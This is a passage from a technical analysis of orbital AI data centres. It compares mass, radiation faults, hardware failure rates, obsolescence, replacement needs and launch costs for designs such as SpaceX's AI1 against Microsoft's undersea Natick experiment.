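| Turyshev's 1 MW case | 34–59 | 17–29 |
| AI1, as SpaceX describes it | 14 | 70 |
| Musk's 2025 figure | 10 | 100 |
| Gaalema and colleagues' integrated panels | 9 | 112.5 |
| Bargatin and colleagues' tethered units | 5 | 200 |

SpaceX's first design therefore falls short of Musk's figure. If the 70 kW per ton refers to AI1's peak power, the satellite would weigh about 2.1 tons, or about 18 kg per kilowatt of average computing power. SpaceX has not specified whether the figure uses peak or average power, or whether the ton includes the computers.

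Most of the dispute is about how light solar panels and radiators can become. With Turyshev's values, AI1's solar panels would weigh 1,500 kg and its radiator 550 kg, leaving only about 90 kg for computers, frame, lasers, batteries and engines. SpaceX must therefore expect much lighter parts. At 200 watts per kilogram, the solar panels would weigh 750 kg, leaving a more believable 840 kg for everything besides the panels and radiator.

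Much of the solar and radiator mass that Turyshev calls a "physics floor" reflects present technology. Surveyed solar panels produce 30 to 165 watts per kilogram, and surveyed radiators weigh 2 to 10 kg per square meter. At the best end of both ranges, with no losses or absorbed heat, the panels and radiators alone would weigh about 12 kg per kilowatt. Musk's figure therefore requires hardware lighter than the best in these ranges. That wouldn't violate the Stefan-Boltzmann law, but Turyshev's estimate is the better guide to what engineers could build now.

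Gaalema and colleagues propose combining solar cells, computer and radiator in a single panel 1.7 m on a side and 6.4 mm thick. The cells face the sun. An insulating gap separates them from a vapor chamber, a flat sealed container with a little water inside. The water evaporates next to the chips, condenses across the rest of the chamber and seeps back through a wick. This cycle spreads 1 kW of heat over the panel's back without a pump.

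The radiator in this design runs at only 35 °C and is as large as the solar array. The design saves mass because the vapor chamber also supports the solar cells, which then need no separate frame. The chips stay near 41 °C. A full satellite would have about 16,600 panels in a strip 20 m wide and 2.2 km long, and a puncture would disable only one of them. The satellite would weigh 150 tons and supply 16 MW. Almost every part, including the solar cells and the chips, would have to be custom-made, so the 9 kg per kilowatt is a target for hardware that hasn't been built.

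Bargatin and colleagues propose an even lighter radiator than Turyshev does. Their design, which is also preliminary, would string thousands of 2 kW units, each weighing 10 kg, along a tether. Each unit's radiator would measure 2 by 3 m and weigh 5 kg, or about 0.8 kg per square meter, a sixth of what Turyshev assumes.

By Turyshev's figures, putting Northern Isles' 224 kW of computers into orbit would take about 560 m² of radiating surface and 1,260 m² of solar panels, with a total mass of 8 to 13 tons. Musk's figures give a little over 2 tons. On the seabed, Microsoft needed only pumps and heat exchangers for cooling, because the ocean absorbed the heat. A satellite must carry radiators, but it gets near-constant sunlight, while Microsoft's vessel depended on the grid. Orbit therefore makes more sense for a company that is short of electricity than for one looking for cheaper cooling.

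## Tests of computers in orbit and under radiation

Microsoft attributed Natick's low failure rate mainly to dry nitrogen, the absence of people, and cool, steady temperatures. Orbit closely matches the first two, because nobody touches the machines there and a vacuum has no moisture or oxygen to corrode them. A little atomic oxygen remains at 600 km and erodes plastics on a satellite's outer surfaces, but a closed metal box keeps it away from the electronics.

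The vacuum makes cooling harder, though. Natick's nitrogen carried heat away from every memory module and power supply. Without a gas, each of those parts needs a metal or liquid path to the coolant. SpaceX could instead seal the computers in a gas-filled box, but that would add mass.

Of Natick's advantages, cool temperatures are the least likely to carry over to orbit. The radiator calculations suggest that AI1's chips will run at about 100 °C. At that temperature, the Arrhenius model with an activation energy of 0.5 electronvolts predicts that chips will fail about 2.4 times as often as at 80 °C and 6.5 times as often as at 60 °C. The larger factor would cancel most of Natick's eightfold advantage in reliability. The model may exaggerate the effect of heat, and designers can keep memory and power supplies cooler than processors, so these figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

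AI1 would pass through Earth's shadow some 6,700 times in five years. If batteries keep the computers at full load during each pass, the computers' temperature will barely change. If SpaceX pauses them to save battery mass, the chips will cool and reheat each time, which strains their solder joints and could break more computers. As a rule of thumb, doubling the temperature swing cuts the number of cycles a joint survives to about a quarter.

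Satellites also face launch vibration, debris and radiation. Northern Isles was exposed to less radiation than an ordinary data center, because 36 m of seawater stops nearly all the cosmic-ray neutrons that cause computer errors on land.

### Two kinds of radiation damage

The radiation that hits computers in low orbit is mainly protons trapped in Earth's magnetic field and cosmic rays, which are fast atomic nuclei from beyond the solar system. This radiation can damage a computer gradually or suddenly.

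Total ionizing dose is the radiation a chip absorbs over its life, measured in rads (one rad is 0.01 joules per kilogram). The radiation traps electric charge in the chip's insulating layers, which gradually degrades the chip.

A single-event effect is an error or failure caused by one energetic particle striking a chip. The particle may flip a stored bit from 0 to 1, crash the computer or, in the worst case, start a short circuit that destroys the part. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits to repair most single flips. Silent errors, in which the chip produces a wrong result and nothing reports a fault, are the hardest to handle.

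### Servers on the International Space Station

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) ran the orbital test most like Natick. In August 2017 it sent two unmodified servers, together called Spaceborne Computer-1, to the International Space Station and kept two identical ones on Earth. The pair in orbit ran for about 1.6 years, although the longest life anyone had publicly predicted for them was four days, according to Tech Briefs.

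*Storage in Space Enables and Accelerates Edge of the Edge Computing* (Fernandez, 2023) reports 53,936 completed experiments, all successful. With no failures in that many runs, the true failure rate is probably below 1 in 18,000 runs. The servers also survived the launch and started up again after splashing down in the Pacific.

Storage was much less reliable. Nine of the 20 solid-state drives and one of the four power supplies failed, according to The Register's *HPE's Eng Lim Goh on spaceborne computers, NASA medals* (2019). Spare copies of the data and spare power supplies kept both servers working. Natick's definition of a failure is unsettled, and the number of HPE servers that failed depends on which definition is used. At least one of the two failed if one bad drive counts as a server failure, but neither did if a server has to stop working altogether.

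Radiation may not have caused the drive failures. Some drives worked again after a reboot, so Goh, who led the experiment, suspected their controllers. In HPE's *The unusual art of data storage in space*, Tyler Nelson of the drive maker Kioxia later blamed a supercapacitor, a part that stores a little energy. Kioxia no longer uses that type.

Later drives did much better. Spaceborne Computer-2 reached the station in 2021, and HPE sent up a refreshed version with 16 new drives in early 2024. In October 2025, KIOXIA's *How SSDs Enable Experiments in Space on the ISS* reported no problems with any of them. The two sets of drives had been in use for similar periods. If they had been equally likely to fail, the chance of all nine failures falling in the first set would have been about 1 in 560. The choice of drive therefore probably mattered more than being in space. However, zero failures among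 16 drives is still compatible with a true failure share of up to 17 percent, and the evidence comes from the drives' manufacturer.

HPE planned a blind inspection to separate the effects of space from ordinary aging. Peckham (2019), in *HPE's Spaceborne Computer Returns to Earth*, reported that inspectors would receive four copies of each part that had failed, two from orbit and two from the ground servers, without knowing which were which. HPE appears not to have published the results. The accounts of the mission also don't say how many drives failed on the ground, which a comparison like Natick's needs.

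*On the Edge of the Edge* (Smith, 2021) reports that memory errors the hardware could correct were more common in the servers in orbit than in those on the ground. HPE ran one server in orbit as fast as possible and the other as slowly as possible, and both had about the same number of these errors, so an operator probably can't avoid radiation errors just by slowing its chips down.

HPE protected the servers with software. When a reading went outside its normal range, the software slowed the server, then idled it and finally shut it down. It also stopped using any block of memory that kept needing corrections. Spaceborne Computer-2 recorded four flipped bits in a processor's cache during the solar storm of May 2024.

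The station differs from a satellite in ways that limit what HPE's test can show. It has breathable air and a crew, so HPE tested neither of the two Natick conditions that orbit should reproduce. An astronaut's knee once hit the emergency power switch and crashed the system, which is anecdotal evidence for keeping people away. The station also cooled the servers with its own water loops, although DCD reported that this cooling was sometimes limited.

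Weightlessness also let loose wires drift toward the fans, which wore the wires down and filled the case with dust, according to HPE (2024). HPE tied the wires down in the next version. A design flaw like this is easy to fix once found, but an operator that launches thousands of identical satellites before finding one would have the same flaw in all of them.

The station also gets much less radiation than AI1 would. Its walls are thick, it flies lower, and it avoids the poles, where Earth's magnetic field gives less protection. Instruments inside typically measure around 10 rad a year, compared with the 150 rad Google expects in an orbit like AI1's. HPE's servers therefore absorbed about as much radiation in 1.6 years as AI1's chips would in 40 days.

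### Google's chips in a proton beam

Google tested a large AI chip, its Trillium tensor processing unit (TPU), at much higher doses. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers placed the chip and its host server in a beam of 67 MeV protons at the University of California, Davis. The chip ran memory tests, calculations and a language-model-style workload during the exposure.

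The researchers assumed a dawn-dusk orbit and shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminum. They expected about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over five years. The beam could deliver the five-year dose in 45 seconds at its strongest setting and in about six hours at its weakest.

The chip's high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory beside the processor, first behaved irregularly at a total dose of 2,000 rad, almost three times the five-year dose. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose tested, which the researchers gave to only one chip. Bargatin and colleagues cite NASA tests in which commercial graphics chips survived 6,000 rad without permanent failure, though some needed resets.

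A higher orbit could eliminate that margin. Bargatin and colleagues estimate a dose of about 1,000 rad a year at 1,600 km, even behind a shield of water and aluminum about 20 mm thick. At that rate, Trillium's memory would reach 2,000 rad in two years. SpaceX is authorized to operate its satellites only up to 1,002 km, which keeps them out of the worst of this radiation.

The shielding would also add little mass. Aluminum 10 mm thick weighs 27 kg per square meter, so a box with 4 m² of surface would weigh 108 kg, about 5 percent of a 2.1-ton AI1.

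Single-event effects are a bigger problem. The table converts Google's measurements into yearly rates at 150 rad a year. The last column applies these rates to a satellite with 72 AI chips and 36 host processors, on the rough assumption that Nvidia's hardware is as sensitive as Google's.

| Fault | Dose per event | Events per year, each chip or host | On one satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent wrong result | about 17 rad | 8.8 | 1.7 a day |
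| Memory error that can't be corrected | 44 rad | 3.4 | one every 36 hours |
| Crash of an AI chip | 5,000 rad | 0.03 | about 2 a year |
| Crash of a host server | 450 rad (processor), 400 rad (memory) | 0.7 | one every two weeks |

Nvidia's chips could be more sensitive to radiation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that chips became less sensitive to single-event effects as transistors shrank, but this trend ended around the 5-nanometer generation.

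These rates look tolerable for inference, the running of a trained model to answer users. At one inference per second, Google's silent error rate is about one per 3 million inferences. Many flipped bits would not change the answer, and one that did would usually spoil only a single reply. After a crash, another chip can repeat the work.

Training is more vulnerable because thousands of chips repeatedly combine their results into one model, so a wrong number from one chip can spread to all of them. At Google's rates, a training run on 10,000 chips would have a silent error about every six minutes and an uncorrectable memory error about every 15 minutes. If each memory error forced a restart from the last saved state and set the run back five minutes, the run would lose about a third of its time. Google's researchers say the effect on training needs more study.

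*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends reducing these errors by combining error-correcting memory, regular saves, checks on outputs and repeated calculation of the most critical steps. Repeating every calculation would catch most silent errors, but a 120 kW satellite would then do only as much useful work as a 60 kW one. Checking only important results takes much less computing.

Some faults may also start outside the processor. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes a test of a much smaller AI system that ran an image-recognition network in a proton beam. All nine faults whose onset the researchers recorded occurred under a 4 cm beam that covered the chip, its memory and nearby circuits, and none occurred under a 2 cm beam centered on the chip. The program did not crash, and the system log, a limited memory test and power readings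 showed nothing wrong, so an operator would have had to check the network's answers to notice the faults.

A proton beam gives good estimates of error rates per rad, but it can't show how long a computer will last. It has none of the heavier nuclei found in cosmic rays, which deposit far more charge in a single strike. It also delivers five years of radiation in minutes, without the heat, temperature cycles and mechanical wear that would accumulate over that time. Natick's servers mostly avoided ordinary failures from causes like these, and Google's test did not measure them.

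### A single AI chip in orbit

Starcloud, an American startup, launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a powerful data-center chip, in November 2025. The company says it ran Google's Gemma language model on the chip and used it to train a small model. This shows that such a chip can survive a launch and do useful work in a vacuum, without the crew, air or water-cooling loops of a space station.

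One chip provides almost no information about failure rates. Even if it ran for a year without failing, the chance of failure in a year could still be as high as 95 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The chip could be much more informative about errors, because at Google's rates it should make about nine silent ones a year. Starcloud could therefore check the beam results by repeatedly running calculations with known answers. There is no public count of the chip's errors, restarts or working hours.

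A successor, Starcloud-2, will carry a cluster of AI chips and some Bitcoin-mining chips. In late September 2026, Starcloud still planned to launch it before the end of the year, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Bitcoin-bányász műholdat indít a Starcloud* (2026). The company raised $250 million in August, but Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, expects it to struggle to book launches after SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028.

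SpaceX's first AI1 satellite could be a larger test. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia unveiled its computer, Kyber Galaxy, which the two companies designed together (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the computer fits 72 AI chips and 36 processors into a third of the usual space. If none of the 72 chips failed in a year, the true annual failure rate would probably be below about 4 percent. That result would be useful, but it would depend heavily on whether that particular satellite worked, because the chips would share one cooling system and one power supply.

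### Failures of the satellite itself

Natick's failure counts cover the servers inside a vessel that never failed. A constellation's capacity depends on both levels:

capacity still working = share of satellites working × share of computers working inside them

SpaceX's Starlink satellites provide the best evidence about the first share. Satellites of this kind have a design life of about five years, according to van Berkel. In February 2024, SpaceX said it had begun bringing down 406 of the nearly 6,000 Starlink satellites launched by then (about 7 percent), and that 17 (about 0.3 percent of those launched) could no longer maneuver. Neither figure is a true failure rate, because the 406 include working satellites that SpaceX chose to retire and the 17 leave out dead satellites that had already burned up.

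Starlink's record is better evidence about AI1's frame, engines and lasers than about its computers. Van Berkel reports that Starlink uses radiation-hardened chips. These are more expensive and slower than ordinary chips and several generations behind them, so van Berkel rules them out for affordable AI computing in orbit. AI1 will also have much larger solar panels and a pumped radiator, so even its spacecraft parts may not match Starlink's reliability.

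The risk from debris grows with the number of satellites. When a server failed in Northern Isles, Microsoft lost one of several hundred, but a serious collision could destroy all 72 of a satellite's AI chips. A large constellation could tolerate one such loss, since Turyshev calculates that a 100 kW satellite is 0.01 percent of a 1 GW system. But the fragments could hit other satellites, especially in the tight formations that some designers propose for training.

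### An orbital version of Natick's experiment

None of these tests matches Natick's comparison of hundreds of servers with a control group.

| Test | Hardware exposed | Control group | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Isles | 855 servers | 135 servers | 25 months |
| Spaceborne Computer-1 | 2 servers, 20 drives | 2 servers | about 1.6 years |
| Starcloud's first satellite | 1 AI chip | none reported | from November 2025 |
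| Google's proton beam | a small number of chips | none needed for error rates | minutes to hours |

SpaceX could run a better experiment with its first few satellites by randomly assigning computers from one production batch to three groups. The first would go into orbit. The second would stay on Earth in sealed boxes with the same internal conditions, coolant temperatures and pauses, so the main differences would be launch, weightlessness and radiation. The third would run in an ordinary data center with technicians, to test whether leaving sealed computers alone is better than repairing them.

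All three groups would do the same work, including calculations with known answers to catch silent errors. SpaceX would need to define a failure in advance and report separate counts of chips that recovered after a restart, chips that died, and chips lost with a whole satellite. The test should last five years, because Natick's ended before anyone could see whether the servers wore out.

The number of satellites needed for a test depends on how large a difference in failure rates SpaceX wants to detect. If 5.9 percent of the chips on Earth fail in two years, the same share as Natick's control servers, and twice that share fail in orbit, a test would need about 360 chips in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The group in orbit would take five satellites.

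Chips on the same satellite tend to fail together, however, because they share pumps and power. If the correlation between their failures were 0.05, the required number would rise by a factor of:

1 + (72 − 1) × 0.05 = 4.55

That would take about 23 satellites, a tiny part of the planned constellation. The chips on the ground could do paid work throughout the test, so the control groups would cost SpaceX relatively little.

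## Maintenance records: what follows when hardware cannot be repaired or upgraded

Microsoft made no repairs inside Northern Isles. Divers could have reached the hull but not opened it on the seabed, so repairing the computers would have meant waiting for calm seas and spending a day raising the whole vessel.

Once the vessel was ashore, the computers were fairly easy to reach. According to Microsoft's 2020 account, the crew power-washed the cylinder and trucked it to a yard in the north of Scotland, where Naval Group unbolted one end and slid the racks out. Microsoft planned to reload each vessel every five years, so one hull would have held four sets of servers over 20 years.

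Microsoft never tried reloading the vessel, though. It wrote on its project page that it would recycle Northern Isles, including the steel vessel, heat exchangers and servers, after a single load. Nobody knows how much work a hull would have needed after five years in seawater before it could be submerged again.

A satellite in low orbit carries only one load of hardware. The operator normally steers it into the atmosphere at the end of its life, and its solar panels and radiator burn up with it. On fairly optimistic assumptions about the weight of solar panels, the panels and radiator would make up about 1.3 of AI1's 2.1 tons. SpaceX also asked to leave some dead satellites in high orbits or in orbit around the sun. The FCC deferred that request and accepted the company's debris plan only for satellites below 600 km. SpaceX has no plan to reuse any of its dead satellites.

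Operators who can't reach their hardware lose value in two ways: some of it breaks, and all of it goes out of date.

### How often AI hardware breaks

AI servers break more often than the ordinary servers Natick used. Meta has published one of the most detailed recent records of these failures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) classifies the unexpected interruptions of a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and hardware caused 78 percent of them.

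The chips' high-bandwidth memory was the largest single cause of the interruptions, at 23 percent. Devices on the servers' internal connections caused 18 percent and faulty processors 7 percent. Cooling caused only 2 of the 678 interruptions. This is encouraging for a satellite that depends on its pumps, although Meta's technicians can maintain their pumps.

Meta's hardware seems to have become more reliable. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) recounts that in 2024 the company reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. If the servers in both jobs held eight chips each, the rate fell from 3.8 to 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day.

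IBM's figures look much worse. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures needing vendor repairs. But IBM probably counted whole servers and every kind of hardware fault, and by that count Meta's recent job also had a rate of about 5 percent a month.

The table shows how these rates would affect a data center left unrepaired for five years, assuming that every fault is permanent and, as before, that each Meta server has eight chips.

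| Record | Failure rate | Average share working over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Natick's control group on land | 2.8% of servers a year | 93% |
| Meta's recent job, processors and their memory | about 3.3% of chips a year | 92% |
| Llama 3, processors, memory and chip-to-chip links | about 8% of chips a year | 82% |
| IBM, low end | 2% a month | 58% |
| IBM, high end | 5% a month | 31% |

The IBM rows overstate the loss, because restarting the program clears many faults. *Leto* (2026) cites records from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large training jobs. It also cites a separate study of 256 GPUs in which restarting resolved 73 percent. If those shares applied to IBM's lower failure rate, average working capacity would rise from 58 percent to 65 or 85 percent.

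That is still a large loss, so a sealed box that prevents failures would be more valuable for AI servers than for the ones Microsoft tested. Natick cut a much lower failure rate to an eighth. The same reduction from 2 percent a month would raise the average from 58 to 93 percent, though the heat of AI1's chips could cancel much of that benefit.

Newer chips may also be more fragile. *Leto* cites a study in which Nvidia's H100 chips had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as the older A100. Each H100 had 2.4 times as much memory, so the rate per gigabyte rose by only about a third. But chip designers keep adding memory, which gives each chip more memory that can fail.

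An operator can remove many weak machines before launch. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose operators cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent by tackling recurring faults. They also excluded machines that had failed before, because those were more likely to fail again even after a repair. SpaceX could run its computers on the ground for several weeks and launch only those without faults. Being unable to make repairs in orbit may also matter a little less than it seems, since some repaired machines soon break again.

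In orbit, temporary faults from radiation would probably far outnumber these ordinary faults. At Meta's recent rate, a satellite with 72 AI chips would have an ordinary interruption about every seven weeks, while Google's radiation tests imply an uncorrectable memory error about every 36 hours. Most radiation errors should clear after a restart, so permanent losses could still come mainly from the kinds of faults that technicians fix on land.

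### Why one broken part can idle thousands of chips

The chips in a training job have to exchange results before any of them can take the next step. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs, explains that one failed chip or connection can therefore interrupt the whole job.

Even very reliable parts cause frequent stops at this scale. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of 100,000 network links that each last five years on average. The first would fail in less than half an hour. A part that slows down without failing can be worse, because it is harder to detect and may hold back all the other chips for thousands of steps.

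Meta's engineers worked out the cost for a job on about 100,000 GPUs. They expected a failure every 18 minutes and needed up to 10 minutes to recover from each:

useful time = (18 − 10) ÷ 18 ≈ 44%

Dividing the chips into groups, each with its own complete copy of the model, reduced the loss. When a chip fails, only its group stops. The other groups keep training while the stopped group copies the model's latest state from them and rejoins. This cut the delay from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful time to 80 percent. In a smaller test with 256 GPUs, the method had no significant effect on the quality of the finished model.

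Meta also keeps spare chips running. Without them, finding a replacement for a failed chip could take up to five minutes.

Satellites could use the same software, but spares would be harder to manage. Each of Meta's groups contains thousands of chips, kept within one building because communication over longer distances is slower. A group of 3,000 chips would fill about 42 satellites of AI1's size. If one of those satellites failed, it would have to be replaced by a spare already flying nearby. A technician on land can repair a failed server and return it to the pool of spares, but the pool in orbit would shrink with each failure until the next launch.

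Finding the faulty part is less of a problem, because engineers already do most of that work remotely. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by wrong or invalid numbers to seven servers, although some investigations took days. They then wrote a program that runs the same training steps repeatedly on one server and compares the results. SpaceX could run a similar program from the ground and switch off any computer that gave inconsistent results.

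Inference suits unrepaired hardware better than training does. An operator can run many separate copies of a model, so when one stops, the others can take over its users. Some models are so large that each copy needs many linked chips, and one failure can then stop all of them. *ReviveMoE* describes a way to restart such a copy on its remaining chips without waiting for the broken hardware to return to service. This would be necessary in orbit, where broken hardware is never repaired. If a whole copy fits on one satellite, a failure there need not interrupt any other satellite.

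### How fast the chips lose value

Even a chip that never breaks loses value as better ones appear. According to Nvidia's specifications, the 2020 A100 could perform 312 trillion 16-bit calculations a second on 400 watts, and the 2024 B200 could perform about 2,250 trillion on 1,000 watts. Performance per watt rose 2.9-fold in four years, or about 30 percent a year.

If a chip's market value falls in step with that improvement, its average value over five years, as a share of its original value, is:

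(1 − 1.3⁻⁵) ÷ (5 × ln 1.3) ≈ 0.56

Over five years, the owner gets 56 percent of what the chip would have delivered if it had kept its original value, and by the end of the fifth year the chip is worth 27 percent of that value. The 44 percent lost to obsolescence is about six times the 7 percent that would be lost to failures at the rate of Natick's control group, and about 50 times the loss at the undersea rate.

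Rental prices give some support to the 30 percent assumption. Amazon cut the price of renting its H100 machines by 44 percent in June 2025, about two years after introducing them. The assumption predicts a cut of 41 percent. But prices also depend on supply. In January 2026, Amazon raised the price of reserving H200 machines, a slightly newer type, by about 15 percent. If chips stay scarce, old ones will hold their value better than the formula predicts.

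Owners don't agree on how long to keep their hardware. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the accounting life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. According to Scientific American, chips in orbit need replacing after five to six years, and Brock gives five to seven for a satellite or undersea data center. At seven years, the average value would fall to 46 percent.

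Land operators bear this loss too, but they can discard the chips and keep the building, power supply and cooling. Turyshev estimates that these cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt of computing, or $1.2 million to $4.8 million for a data center with AI1's average power. Land operators can spread that cost over several generations of chips. Natick's operators could have spread the cost of the vessel in the same way.

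Land operators can also replace chips early. Replacing them every three years instead of every five raises the average value of the installed chips from 56 to 69 percent of new, and the operator has to buy only the chips more often. A satellite operator who wanted the same benefit would also have to replace the solar panels, radiator and engines every three years.

The chips on a satellite also start to age before they do any work. Turyshev points out that the computers' design is fixed at manufacture, before integration, launch and testing in orbit. A six-month wait would reduce their average value over five years of service from 56 to 49 percent. Microsoft waited only a month between finishing Northern Isles and putting it in the water.

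A satellite operator has less reason to retire old chips than a data center operator on land. On land, an old chip uses electricity that a newer one could use more productively, and where grid power is scarce, that alone may justify replacing it. In orbit, every new satellite has its own solar panels, so an old satellite takes no power from it. The old satellite also costs little to keep running, so SpaceX could use it for low-priced jobs until it broke down or ran out of propellant.

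### Computing delivered over a satellite's life

Turyshev combines early failures and aging in one measure. It compares the computing that a satellite could supply if it never failed with the computing it can be expected to deliver. For failures alone, the ratio is:

lifetime penalty = λT ÷ (1 − e^(−λT))

Here λ is the yearly rate at which satellites are permanently lost and T is the planned life in years. With a planned life of five years and λ = 0.10, the penalty is 1.27, so each year of computing costs 27 percent more than it would if every satellite lasted all five years. With λ = 0.20, the penalty is 1.58.

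To include obsolescence, Turyshev adds the yearly rate of chip improvement to λ. An illustrative rate of 0.20 raises the first penalty from 1.27 to 1.93. With the 30 percent improvement derived from Nvidia's specifications, the penalty would be about 2.2, so the satellite would deliver less than half the value of one that never failed or became obsolete. A land data center would avoid only part of this penalty, because its chips become obsolete too.

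A shared fault adds to λ in proportion to the damage. For example, a bad software update that disabled a fifth of the constellation once every ten years would add 0.02 to λ and raise the penalty from 1.27 to 1.33. Customers would experience the loss all at once, but the increase looks modest because it is averaged over many years.

By Turyshev's measure, a company does better if it can replace lost satellites quickly. At λ = 0.10, a year's wait for each replacement would add another 10 percent to the cost. SpaceX could use its own rockets to shorten the wait, or it could keep spare satellites in orbit and pay for computers that do little until something fails.

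### Replacing a million satellites

If SpaceX operated one million satellites and each lasted five years, it would have to replace 200,000 a year, or about 550 a day, to keep the number steady. If each lasted seven years, the figure would fall to about 390 a day. If satellites with a planned life of five years also failed early at a rate of λ = 0.10 per year, they would last 3.9 years on average, and SpaceX would have to replace almost 700 a day.

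SpaceX now retires about 1.4 satellites a day, based on the total for December 2025 through May 2026 in SatNews' *SpaceX Controlled-Deorbit Report Discloses Decommissioning of 260 Starlink Satellites Over Six Months* (2026). The Starmind rate of 550 a day would be nearly 400 times higher. At AI1's weight, that would bring almost 1,200 tons of hardware into the atmosphere every day.

The chips may be harder to supply than the satellites. With 72 AI chips per satellite, SpaceX would need about 14 million a year for replacements alone. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) puts the whole constellation at up to 100 million GPUs, which would mean replacing 20 million a year. Forethought thinks chip production could become the limiting factor within three to five years if Starship's development stays on track. A land data center of the same size would need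 as many new chips if it replaced them on the same schedule, so chip supply limits the scale of the plan more than it counts against putting computers in orbit.

A smaller constellation would be far more manageable. With 10,000 satellites, SpaceX would have 1.2 gigawatts of computing and would need to replace between five and six satellites a day.

### Repair by robot

In principle, a robot could replace a satellite's old computers with new ones, just as Microsoft planned to replace those in its vessels. Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026) lists the difficulty of maintaining and upgrading systems among the main obstacles to orbital computing.

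People have replaced computers in space. Space Shuttle astronauts visited the Hubble telescope five times between 1993 and 2009, and on one visit they installed a new main computer. Robots have done less of this work. In 2007, a US military experiment called Orbital Express used a robotic arm to move a battery and a computer between two satellites designed for the exchange.

Most robotic work since then has been simpler. Northrop Grumman's servicing spacecraft docked with aging communications satellites in 2020 and 2021 and took over their steering, but did not replace any parts. In 2024, after years of delays and rising costs, NASA decided to end OSAM-1, a mission to refuel a satellite that was not designed to be refueled. According to a SatNews headline, two US defense agencies awarded contracts in October 2026 for vehicles that remove satellites from orbit. Such vehicles could remove dead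 data centers but could not install new hardware in them.

Replacing AI1's computers would be harder than moving a battery. The robot would have to disconnect and reconnect power cables, data cables and pumped coolant lines without leaking coolant. SpaceX would need to build every satellite with suitable connectors and docking points, which add mass and can fail. The robots would also have to stay close to the satellites they serve, because moving between differently tilted orbits takes a lot of fuel.

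Even with reliable robots, SpaceX would have to service satellites as often as it would otherwise replace them. Installing new computers in a million satellites every five years would take about 550 visits a day. If each visit took two days, including travel, SpaceX would need at least 1,100 robots working without a break. It would still have to launch the new computers.

Servicing robots would save the most money when launches are expensive, because operators would not have to send up new panels and radiators. But at those prices, there would be few orbital data centers to service. If launches become cheap enough for a large constellation, a new satellite may cost little more than a robot's visit. Servicing would then make sense mainly if satellites were still expensive to build, or if there were only a few large ones. Turyshev assumes no visits by astronauts and treats maintenance as monitoring,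 software updates, spares and replacement.

### Replacement as a form of upgrade

If satellites last five years, SpaceX would replace a fifth of them each year with new ones carrying the latest chips, so the constellation would keep improving without upgrades to individual satellites.

BGR's *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload* describes AI1 as having an interchangeable computer section that can hold hardware from any capable chipmaker. SpaceX has not announced a way to swap this section in orbit, but it could install newer chips at the factory without redesigning the rest of the satellite. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy computer may also go into other companies' spacecraft. A wider market would give Nvidia more reason to keep producing new versions for space.

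Whether replacing satellites is a reasonable way to upgrade depends on what SpaceX has to throw away with the old chips. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* estimates a launch cost of about $74,000 per GPU on Falcon 9 and $1,600 at SpaceX's long-term target for Starship. Launch on Falcon 9 therefore costs more than a leading AI chip typically does, which would make each upgrade far more expensive than on land. At the Starship target, launch would add little to the price of the chip, which a land operator would also have to replace. The remaining extra cost compared with land would be building the rest of the satellite.

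Gradual replacement works well for inference because each satellite can run its own copy of a model. It works less well for training. If SpaceX added a few new satellites to a formation of old ones, the new chips would spend much of their time waiting for the slower ones unless the software gave them more of the work. To get the full benefit of the new chips in a large training job, SpaceX would have to replace the whole formation at once or put the new satellites in a formation of their own.

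## Cost models and evidence of demand for computing in orbit

Launching a gigawatt of computers could cost anywhere from $2 billion to $136 billion, depending on the satellites' weight and the launch cost per kilogram. Orbit could compete with land on cost at the low end of that range, but clearly not at the high end. SpaceX would also need enough customers willing to run their computing in orbit. According to Brock's sources, Microsoft found too few customers for computing on the seabed.

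### Launching 1 GW

The launch cost is a simple product:

launch cost = mass per kilowatt × 1,000,000 kilowatts × launch price per kilogram

Van Berkel uses Musk's figure of 10 kg per kilowatt and expects Starship to launch cargo for $200 per kilogram. The hardware for one gigawatt would then weigh 10,000 tons and cost $2 billion to launch. Turyshev assumes solar panels and radiators closer to existing ones, which weigh about 40 kg per kilowatt, and compares the result with Falcon 9's public price, which works out to about $3,400 per kilogram. At that price, launching the 40,000 tons needed for one gigawatt would cost $136 billion.

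The table adds AI1 and a launch cost of $1,500 per kilogram, which Forethought gives as the current cost. For AI1, it uses 18 kg per kilowatt of average power, a figure that SpaceX's description may imply.

| Mass per kilowatt | At $3,400 per kg | At $1,500 per kg | At $200 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (Musk, van Berkel) | $34 billion | $15 billion | $2 billion |
| 18 kg (AI1) | $61 billion | $27 billion | $3.6 billion |
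| 40 kg (Turyshev) | $136 billion | $60 billion | $8 billion |

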